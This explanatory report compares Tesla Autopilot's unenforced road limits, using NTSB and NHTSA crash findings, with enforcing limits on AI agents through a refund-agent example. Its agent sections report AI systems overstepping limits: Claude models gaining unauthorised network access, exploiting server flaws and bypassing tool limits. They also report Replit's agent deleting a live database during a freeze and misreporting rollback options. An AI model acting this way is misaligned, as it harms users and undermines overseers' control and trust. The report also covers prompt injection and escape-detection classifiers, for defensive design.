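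Tesla therefore used the type of road to cap Autopilot's speed but not to decide whether it could run. The software's road categories also differed from the manual's, since US-27A was "preferred" but was not a limited-access road. The most important limit, on where to use Autopilot, was only advice, like an instruction to keep refunds under £100 when the agent's payments key allows more.

That limit was important because Autopilot couldn't deal with crossing traffic. The NTSB found that Tesla hadn't designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and it didn't identify this one. The weakness would rarely matter on a road without cross traffic.

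The driver could also have prevented the crash. He and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but he neither braked nor steered. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Above 45 mph, the first warning appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, regardless of road type.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Tesla later changed the software so that the timing of the warnings depended on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

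Less than three years after Williston, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a truck that was crossing US 441 from a farm's driveway. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. This time, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause.

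The driver switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds right before it, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. A warning that takes a minute to appear would have come too late, but a check of the road when he switched Autopilot on would have stopped it from engaging.

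A crash at Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 was different because it happened on a freeway, the kind of road Tesla recommended, so restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have made no difference. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved area between the main road and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. A game on his phone had probably distracted him. The Drive reports that he had received two visual alerts early in the trip and that his hands were mostly off the wheel for the last two minutes.

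### The recommendation and the replies

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six makers of Level 2 cars restrict their systems to the conditions they had designed them for. In a letter to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, NTSB (2021) listed its ratings of the replies:

| Maker | Rating in February 2021 |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo | Acceptable |
| Tesla | Unacceptable |

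A maker could give an acceptable reply without having finished the work, and the NTSB kept the recommendation open for all six. It had also asked them to detect inattentive drivers more reliably. Tesla was at one point the only maker that hadn't answered, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *New concerns about over-reliance on driver assistance systems*. Four years after the recommendations, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk that she was "deeply concerned" about Tesla's inaction, IndustryWeek reported.

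In April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* gave a single rating of "acceptable" for the recommendation about the conditions systems are designed for. It had no separate entry for Tesla, so it's unclear whether Tesla's own rating had improved by then.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that makers enforce their systems' limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to, and would instead use its powers if it found that a system "did not perform as designed". That test would not catch the problem at Williston, because Autopilot performed as designed there. NHTSA had already investigated that crash and reported in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that it found no defect in the design of the car's crash-avoidance systems.

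### Tesla's argument about Level 2

Tesla told the NTSB that "ODD limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The crashes make this argument look weaker than it is.

SAE's J3016 supports part of this position, since it leaves the decision to switch on a Level 2 feature to the driver. Carmakers have sold ordinary cruise control on the same basis for decades, and few people think it should be disabled on roads with junctions. The driver may also have information that the map lacks. A straight, empty rural highway with fresh markings could suit Autopilot better than a crowded freeway with roadworks. A feature that switches itself off at a map boundary creates a new risk if the driver doesn't notice. Drivers may also assume that the feature is safe on any road where the car allows it.

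But under J3016 a Level 2 feature still has an ODD, and a driver's choice of where to use Autopilot doesn't change the conditions Tesla designed it for.

PAS 1883 (Khastgir) goes further than J3016 on this point, as it includes a note that a driver should not be able to activate a Level 2 feature outside its ODD. It was published after all three crashes and never bound Tesla, so it isn't evidence that the company broke an accepted rule. But the idea wasn't new. In a 2016 comment quoted by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said driving automation should "self-enforce" its domain instead of relying on users.

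Tesla also overruled drivers' judgment about speed. On a non-preferred road, a driver couldn't set Autopilot to go faster than the cap, even if they judged it safe. Since Tesla accepted that software could limit a driver's choice of speed by type of road, it needed a further reason not to limit which roads drivers could use Autopilot on.

The main weakness of Tesla's argument is that it depends on drivers who understand the system and keep watching. Autopilot could not detect crossing trucks, but a driver would not see it fail until a truck crossed. A driver could use it on US-27A every week without a problem and reasonably conclude that it worked there. The NTSB also cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, which makes the driver unreliable as the only safeguard.

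### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA took a broader look in an investigation called EA22-002, which it opened in June 2022 and closed on 25 April 2024. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them, because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use, or the crash was otherwise outside the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

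| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also reports 49 injuries, all from the earlier crashes that investigators studied in detail. In 109 of those crashes, they could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In a set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

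One fatal crash closely resembles the Williston crash. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

The crashes on slippery roads, which make up 31% of the 467 crashes, are the clearest evidence about the domain because NHTSA describes those conditions as outside Tesla's recommendations. A map of approved roads wouldn't have prevented a crash on an approved road that was wet. To enforce the limit on slippery roads, the car would have to detect poor grip before it lost control.

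The third group has little to do with the domain. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators examined in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. The drivers seem not to have realised that they were now steering.

NHTSA judged Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 cars because it combined weak controls on the driver with a very permissive system. The agency's published counts don't divide the 211 frontal crashes by type of road, so they don't show how many happened outside the domain described in Tesla's manual.

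The crash counts are not crash rates, and differences in reporting make it hard to compare companies by their totals. Tesla mostly received automatic data about a crash only if an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Most other makers relied on customers to report crashes. NHTSA says it therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible.

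### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) estimates that all of them had the defect. NHTSA quotes Tesla's acknowledgement that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring.

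The remedy was a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes more prominent alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and extra checks when drivers use it away from controlled-access roads. Tesla stressed that the recall didn't disable Autosteer. The update therefore took more account of where the car was, but still let drivers decide which roads to use Autosteer on.

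On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Cars with the update had been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's testers had also covered the camera in cars with and without the update, and found no difference in how the warnings began. Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) adds that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

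Nobody knows how many crashes would have happened without the update, so twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that it failed. The opt-in is a more basic weakness, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to choose extra restrictions. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as having the update, or 98.8% of those recalled, but that doesn't show whether drivers behave differently.

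Similar questions have come up about weather. NHTSA's preliminary investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which ran from October 2024 to March 2026, examined Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The agency was concerned that FSD failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance and failed to warn the driver properly.

### A jury and a licensing agency

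In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver two thirds. The driver was using Autopilot and reaching for his dropped phone when his Tesla ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, came to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

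This road also ended in a junction, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot there. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control. By dividing responsibility, the jury rejected the idea that a supervising driver bears all of it, but the split doesn't show how much weight jurors gave to Tesla's failure to restrict which roads Autopilot could be used on.

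In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the name "Autopilot" and its description of Full Self-Driving. The DMV held off suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars, and in February 2026 it announced that Tesla had corrected its marketing. The case bears on Tesla's Level 2 argument, even though it wasn't about where the software would operate, because drivers can choose suitable roads only if they have an accurate idea of what the system can do. NHTSA also thought that the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

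### Systems that enforce their domain

Ford's BlueCruise, also a Level 2 system, has two modes. The hands-free mode works only on "Blue Zone" roads, which are limited-access highways that Ford has approved and a supplier has mapped in detail. The other mode requires hands on the wheel and works on most roads with suitable lane markings. The hands-free mode shows that a maker can enforce a limit on where a system is used even when a human is supervising.

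Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how little that limit covers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford cars on approved highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked.

A camera in each car monitored the driver's eyes, which is more direct than detecting hands on the wheel. But drivers could look away for five seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. Investigators later showed that the camera could mistake looking at a phone above the steering wheel for looking at the road.

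Ford had also set a domain that exceeded the system's abilities. The hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the cruise control was designed to ignore vehicles it had not detected moving, because false alarms could make the car brake for a sign or a bridge. Emergency braking remained available, but Ford didn't expect it to recognise a stationary car in conditions like these. The Philadelphia crash happened in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, but reduced limits didn't restrict the hands-free mode. The NTSB praised the restriction to mapped roads but wanted Ford to also consider speed and road complexity.

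Regulators can make enforcement of the domain a condition of approval. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. A driver can activate one only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The first version limited speed to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system approaches the end of its domain, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must bring the car to a safe stop, beginning no sooner than ten seconds after the signal. This addresses the concern about features that switch off at a boundary, because the system keeps driving until a person has taken control or the car has stopped.

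A company can enforce a boundary most easily on robotaxis, because it owns the cars and chooses the routes. A passenger can't direct a Waymo onto a street outside its service area. Tesla also restricted its robotaxis to a defined area when it launched them in Austin in June 2025. This is consistent with its position on Level 2, since a robotaxi passenger doesn't supervise the driving. It also shows that Tesla was able to limit where a vehicle could drive itself.

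A geographic boundary still doesn't account for everything a vehicle may encounter inside it. School buses, for example, may stop on almost any street, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to examine how well companies that test automated vehicles plan for them.

### The road and the driver

The five crashes that the NTSB investigated can be compared like this:

| Crash | Road within the intended type | Driver attentive | What the system didn't handle |
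|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | No | No | Crossing truck |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Yes | No | Exit beside the lane |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | No | No | Crossing truck |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Yes | No | Stationary car |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Yes | No | Stationary cars |

The evidence for enforcing the domain is strongest in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. Both involved a hazard found on the excluded roads but not on the recommended ones, and a map check would have kept Autopilot off. In the Mountain View crash and the two Ford crashes, a road restriction either already existed or would have changed nothing.

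Every driver in the table was inattentive, so these cases can't show how much danger using Autopilot on the wrong type of road adds when the driver is watching. The table has no attentive drivers partly because no one investigates when an attentive driver on US-27A sees a truck and brakes.

Keeping Autopilot off might not have saved the two drivers in Florida, because people also crash while distracted in ordinary cars. But the NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated things, and looked away from the road for longer, when a Level 2 system was on. Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads might therefore help both by removing a system that can't handle the hazard and by giving the driver a reason to watch the road. The second effect is harder to claim at Delray Beach, where Autopilot had been on for only ten seconds, although the driver may have learned to trust it on earlier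 trips.

Crash rates per mile would help to separate the two causes if manufacturers reported them by road type and included data on where drivers were looking. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with these systems on. In 2024, NHTSA still couldn't establish how often cars crash with Autopilot engaged.

The same Ford car enforces a limit on roads in one mode and not in the other, but the mode without the limit also requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A difference in crash rates between the modes could therefore come from the roads or from the drivers. A carmaker could run a cleaner test by adding a road restriction through a software update, leaving the driver monitoring unchanged, and comparing all crashes on the newly excluded roads before and after the update, including those that happen with the system off.

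## Enforcing an agent's limits and responding when it leaves them

Tesla left its limit on roads in the owner's manual, though it could have put it in the car's software. The shop can similarly put its £100 refund limit in a usage policy, in the model's instructions, or in software that checks each request. The model's developer can also train some limits into it.

| Where the limit is | Who can break it | How somebody would notice |
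|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anyone who uses the agent | An audit or a complaint |
| Instruction in the prompt | The model, sometimes because a stranger's text misled it | Somebody compares the instruction with the logs or the payments |
| The model's training | The model, in situations the training didn't cover | Tests before release, or incidents afterwards |
| Harness or operating system | A person who configures it wrongly, or an agent that finds another route | A refusal leaves a record, but a missing check doesn't |

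A usage policy is a set of rules for people, such as a model company's terms of service or a page in the shop's staff handbook. It may never be given to the model. If an employee uses the refund agent to pay a friend, the policy doesn't stop the payment, and the shop finds out only when somebody audits the accounts. The policy is still worth having because it gives the shop grounds to discipline the employee.

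An instruction in the prompt at least reaches the model. It takes a minute to write and can express limits that software can't check, such as "don't argue with customers". But the model can misread it or obey a conflicting instruction in a customer's email. In the retail and airline tests by Kamath and colleagues, models without an enforcement system broke the rules about a fifth of the time. The shop gets no alert when this happens, and the agent's report may be wrong, so the shop has to check the payments record.

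Training can make a model avoid certain actions wherever people use it, so the shop benefits without doing anything. However, the shop can't read or edit a trained limit, and a model company is unlikely to train its model on one shop's £100 rule. Nobody knows exactly where a trained limit stops working.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which training didn't prevent Claude models from gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The false description doesn't fully explain what happened, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Anthropic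 considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. The models in the tests also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

The same incidents show how a technical barrier can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August or later. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, which revealed no other cases of similar severity. A working network block would have prevented the access and recorded the attempts at the time.

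Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster response. A classifier checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also looked for past escapes from its sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find that models had used configuration mistakes, so the weakness seems to have been in how people set up the sandbox rather than in the sandbox itself.

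A harness rule about the refund tool can't stop a payment sent from a shell. The operating system can restrict every program the agent starts, including one the agent has just written, but it has much less information about refunds, so the £100 limit has to stay in the harness.

### How far the Autopilot comparison goes

An agent whose limits are only in its prompt looks a lot like Autopilot. The comparison depends on whether agents have the same kind of unenforced limit and supervisor as Autopilot, and whether they behave the same way when they reach the limit.

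A software agent, like an automated vehicle, can leave a limit that is stated but not enforced. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the software did not block the deletion.

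When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. This isn't good evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for any mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, in Masad's words "to prevent this categorically". This change enforced the limit through software instead of an instruction, as a road check would have done for Autopilot.

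Like Tesla, Replit could have applied its limit earlier, because software can distinguish a live database from a development copy. Some limits on an agent can't be checked this way. For example, no field in a request shows whether a refund is fair, so a shop that leaves fairness to the prompt isn't making Tesla's mistake.

Software agents, like some automated vehicles, rely on a human supervisor, who has similar reasons to stop paying attention. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let agents make more decisions on their own, partly to save time. Unlike a car in traffic, an agent can wait for the supervisor's answer, but only if the harness holds the action until then. If the approval step is only an instruction in the prompt, the model can ignore it and act without review.

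The comparison with Autopilot does not hold when an agent reaches a limit, because the agent chooses its own steps and some of them may take it around the restriction. With Autopilot, the driver chose the route, so the system never looked for a way onto an unsuitable road.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude went beyond its limits on real websites and systems. In different cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, got around limits on its own web tool, or submitted sensitive forms that it shouldn't have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed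 the White House and notified the government agencies whose sites were involved.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, the cases Anthropic described in detail came from harmless tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. They are therefore more relevant to a shop than the cybersecurity incidents, even though they did less damage. Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the restriction instead of stopping. The report is a collection of examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

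A check that would have been enough for Autopilot may be too weak for an agent, because a driver has to steer when the car blocks Autopilot from switching on, while an agent still has an unfinished task and other tools when the harness blocks one tool call. The shop should attach its limit to the money or the data, so that it applies however the agent tries to reach them, and should treat repeated refusals as a reason to end the task.

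Written limits still help. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundary. But it points out that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it combines training with classifiers and other defences.

Anthropic's immediate response was more drastic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, and the Korean summary adds that this will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. In effect, Anthropic shrank the domain until it has better evidence, as a vehicle developer might, but a customer who needs an agent to browse the web can't do the same.

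### What to do when stopping isn't safe

A vehicle outside its domain can usually stop, but whether the refund agent can safely stop depends on how far it has got. Suppose the cracked kettle takes four steps:

1. The agent reads the order.
2. The payments company refunds £38.
3. The harness marks the order as refunded.
4. The agent emails the customer.

Stopping the agent after it reads the order does no harm, and stopping it just before it sends the email is only a nuisance. But if it stops after issuing the refund and before recording it, the customer has the money while the order still looks unrefunded, so the next session could refund the £38 again.

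The shop can reduce this danger by having the harness mark the order "refund pending" before it sends the payment request. If the agent then halts before the final record, staff can see that they should check with the payments company. The shop still needs to choose a fallback for the agent, which can be to pause, roll back, hand over or finish safely.

Pausing keeps the session as it is and holds the next tool call. It suits temporary problems, such as a fraud check that is down for ten minutes. The shop keeps running during the pause, and a member of staff may refund the kettle, so the harness has to read the order again before the agent continues. Pausing also has no effect on a request that has already been sent. If the payments interface never responded, the refund may or may not have happened, and the harness has to look it up before anyone tries again.

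Rolling back means restoring an earlier version, and it works best when the damage is confined to data that the shop controls. It can also remove good work. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback undoes the user's edits as well as the AI's, along with database changes and the AI's conversation. Lemkin's agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. Anyone deciding whether to roll back should therefore check which backups exist rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

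A rollback cannot retrieve a sent email or a paid refund. Restoring the shop's database can even make things worse if it removes the record of a refund the customer has already received, because this creates the same mismatch that makes stopping dangerous. Before restoring anything, the shop needs a list of the actions that took effect outside its own systems.

Handing over means giving the task to a person. The shop has more time for this than a Level 3 car, because a paused refund can wait until morning. Telling staff what has already happened is harder. The harness should list which calls ran and which received a response, since a summary written by the model may omit the model's own mistake. The person also needs the authority to fix the problem, such as permission to cancel a payment.

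Finishing safely means completing only the steps that leave the records consistent and blocking any new refund, much as a car drives on briefly to reach the shoulder. Once the payments company has confirmed the £38 refund, ordinary code in the harness can mark the order as refunded and close the session without involving the model. Keeping the model out matters most when someone suspects that a hidden instruction has taken over the agent, because letting the model finish the work would give the attacker more time.

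The right choice depends on the reason for the exit and on what the agent has already done:

| What happened | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| An email is in Polish, and the agent hasn't paid anything | Hand over to staff |
| The fraud check goes down before a £38 refund | Pause, then check the order again |
| The payments interface doesn't reply to a refund request | Pause, and look up the payment before retrying |
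| The agent overwrites its notes on a customer | Roll back the notes |
| The harness detects a hidden instruction after a refund | Let the harness finish the record, end the session and alert staff |

Anthropic's classifier ends the task as soon as it blocks an action. This makes sense in a test, where an unfinished task does little harm, but the shop would have to add the step that completes the record.

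The model also needs an approved way to give up on a task. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to stop the task in some of the cybersecurity incidents. The shop could add a tool that passes a case to staff and count its use as an acceptable result. This might make workarounds less common, though it would need testing.

### The three-layer proposal

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026 by Saddek Bensalem and colleagues, combines an ODD for agents with a minimal risk condition. It proposes three layers of checks, each placed where the information it needs first becomes available:

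- The user layer checks the agent's plan before the agent observes anything. It considers whether the person may make the request, whether the plan matches it, and whether the plan complies with policy and ethical rules.
- The operational layer compares current conditions with the ODD before the agent acts.
- The functional layer monitors the action while it is under way, including physical quantities such as force and distance.

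In the main example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if residents need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. The user layer would reject a plan that ignored the rest periods. The operational layer detects that a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it removes that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still within the ODD if the robot keeps to a lower speed. In Room 18, somebody has moved the furniture, so the functional layer reports the obstacle and the system makes a new plan.

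The robot therefore doesn't have to abandon the whole job when one room is outside its domain. When limits from different layers conflict, the strictest applies. For the shop, a £100 limit from the user layer and a £20 limit from the operational layer would give a limit of £20.

The ODD has five dimensions. The physical, perceptual and contextual ones cover matters such as obstacles, sensors and time of day, much as vehicle taxonomies do. Bensalem and colleagues add governance, such as who has authorised what, and social context, such as privacy. The agent is either inside this domain or outside it. A separate "autonomy envelope" determines how much freedom it has while inside:

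E = (L, Π, H)

L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may work before a checkpoint. If the shop's fraud check went down, the harness could require staff approval, remove refunds above £20 from the permitted actions, and set a checkpoint after every refund. The agent could then continue with less freedom. If the agent is outside the ODD or a critical failure occurs, the minimal risk condition applies. This planned response brings the agent to a safe state and may involve restricting the plan or having a person take over.

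The paper also shows how to combine the layers' reliability. If U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers each do their job, then:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. If those were real measurements, about one run in seven would involve a failure, which is far too many for a care home.

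If we know only how reliable each layer is separately, we can calculate the minimum probability that all three work by adding their probabilities and subtracting 2. The paper's figures give 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. If the operational layer fell to 0.75, the minimum would drop to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.73, so the shop couldn't make up for a poor check of current conditions just by writing better policies.

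Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments testing the architecture. They chose the probabilities with published results for other systems in mind, and acknowledge that standard statistical methods can't readily supply real ones. The steps in an agent's run depend on one another, a single model may cause several layers to fail together, and a new model would need new estimates. The formula also measures only safety, so a layer that blocked every action would get a perfect score.

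The claim that any adequate design needs at least three layers suits the robot better than the refund agent. In such a design, the first check must finish before the agent observes anything, on the grounds that physical actions are generally irreversible. But the refund agent has to observe an email to learn its task, and it plans each step after seeing the result of the last one. It can read the email and the order without doing irreversible harm. The shop would do better to check both its policy and the current conditions just before each payment.

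The functional layer is also useful for software agents that don't control a robot. When an agent issues a large batch of refunds, the layer could check the conditions between refunds, whereas a gateway checks them only once.

The care robot can often reach a safe state by standing still. For the refund agent, the shop could define the minimal risk condition like this:

> No payment request is waiting for an answer. Every refund in the payments record also appears in the order record. The agent can't issue refunds or send emails. A named member of staff is responsible for the case.

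A tester could interrupt the agent after each tool call, and again while a payment request is waiting for a reply, to see whether the harness reaches that state every time.
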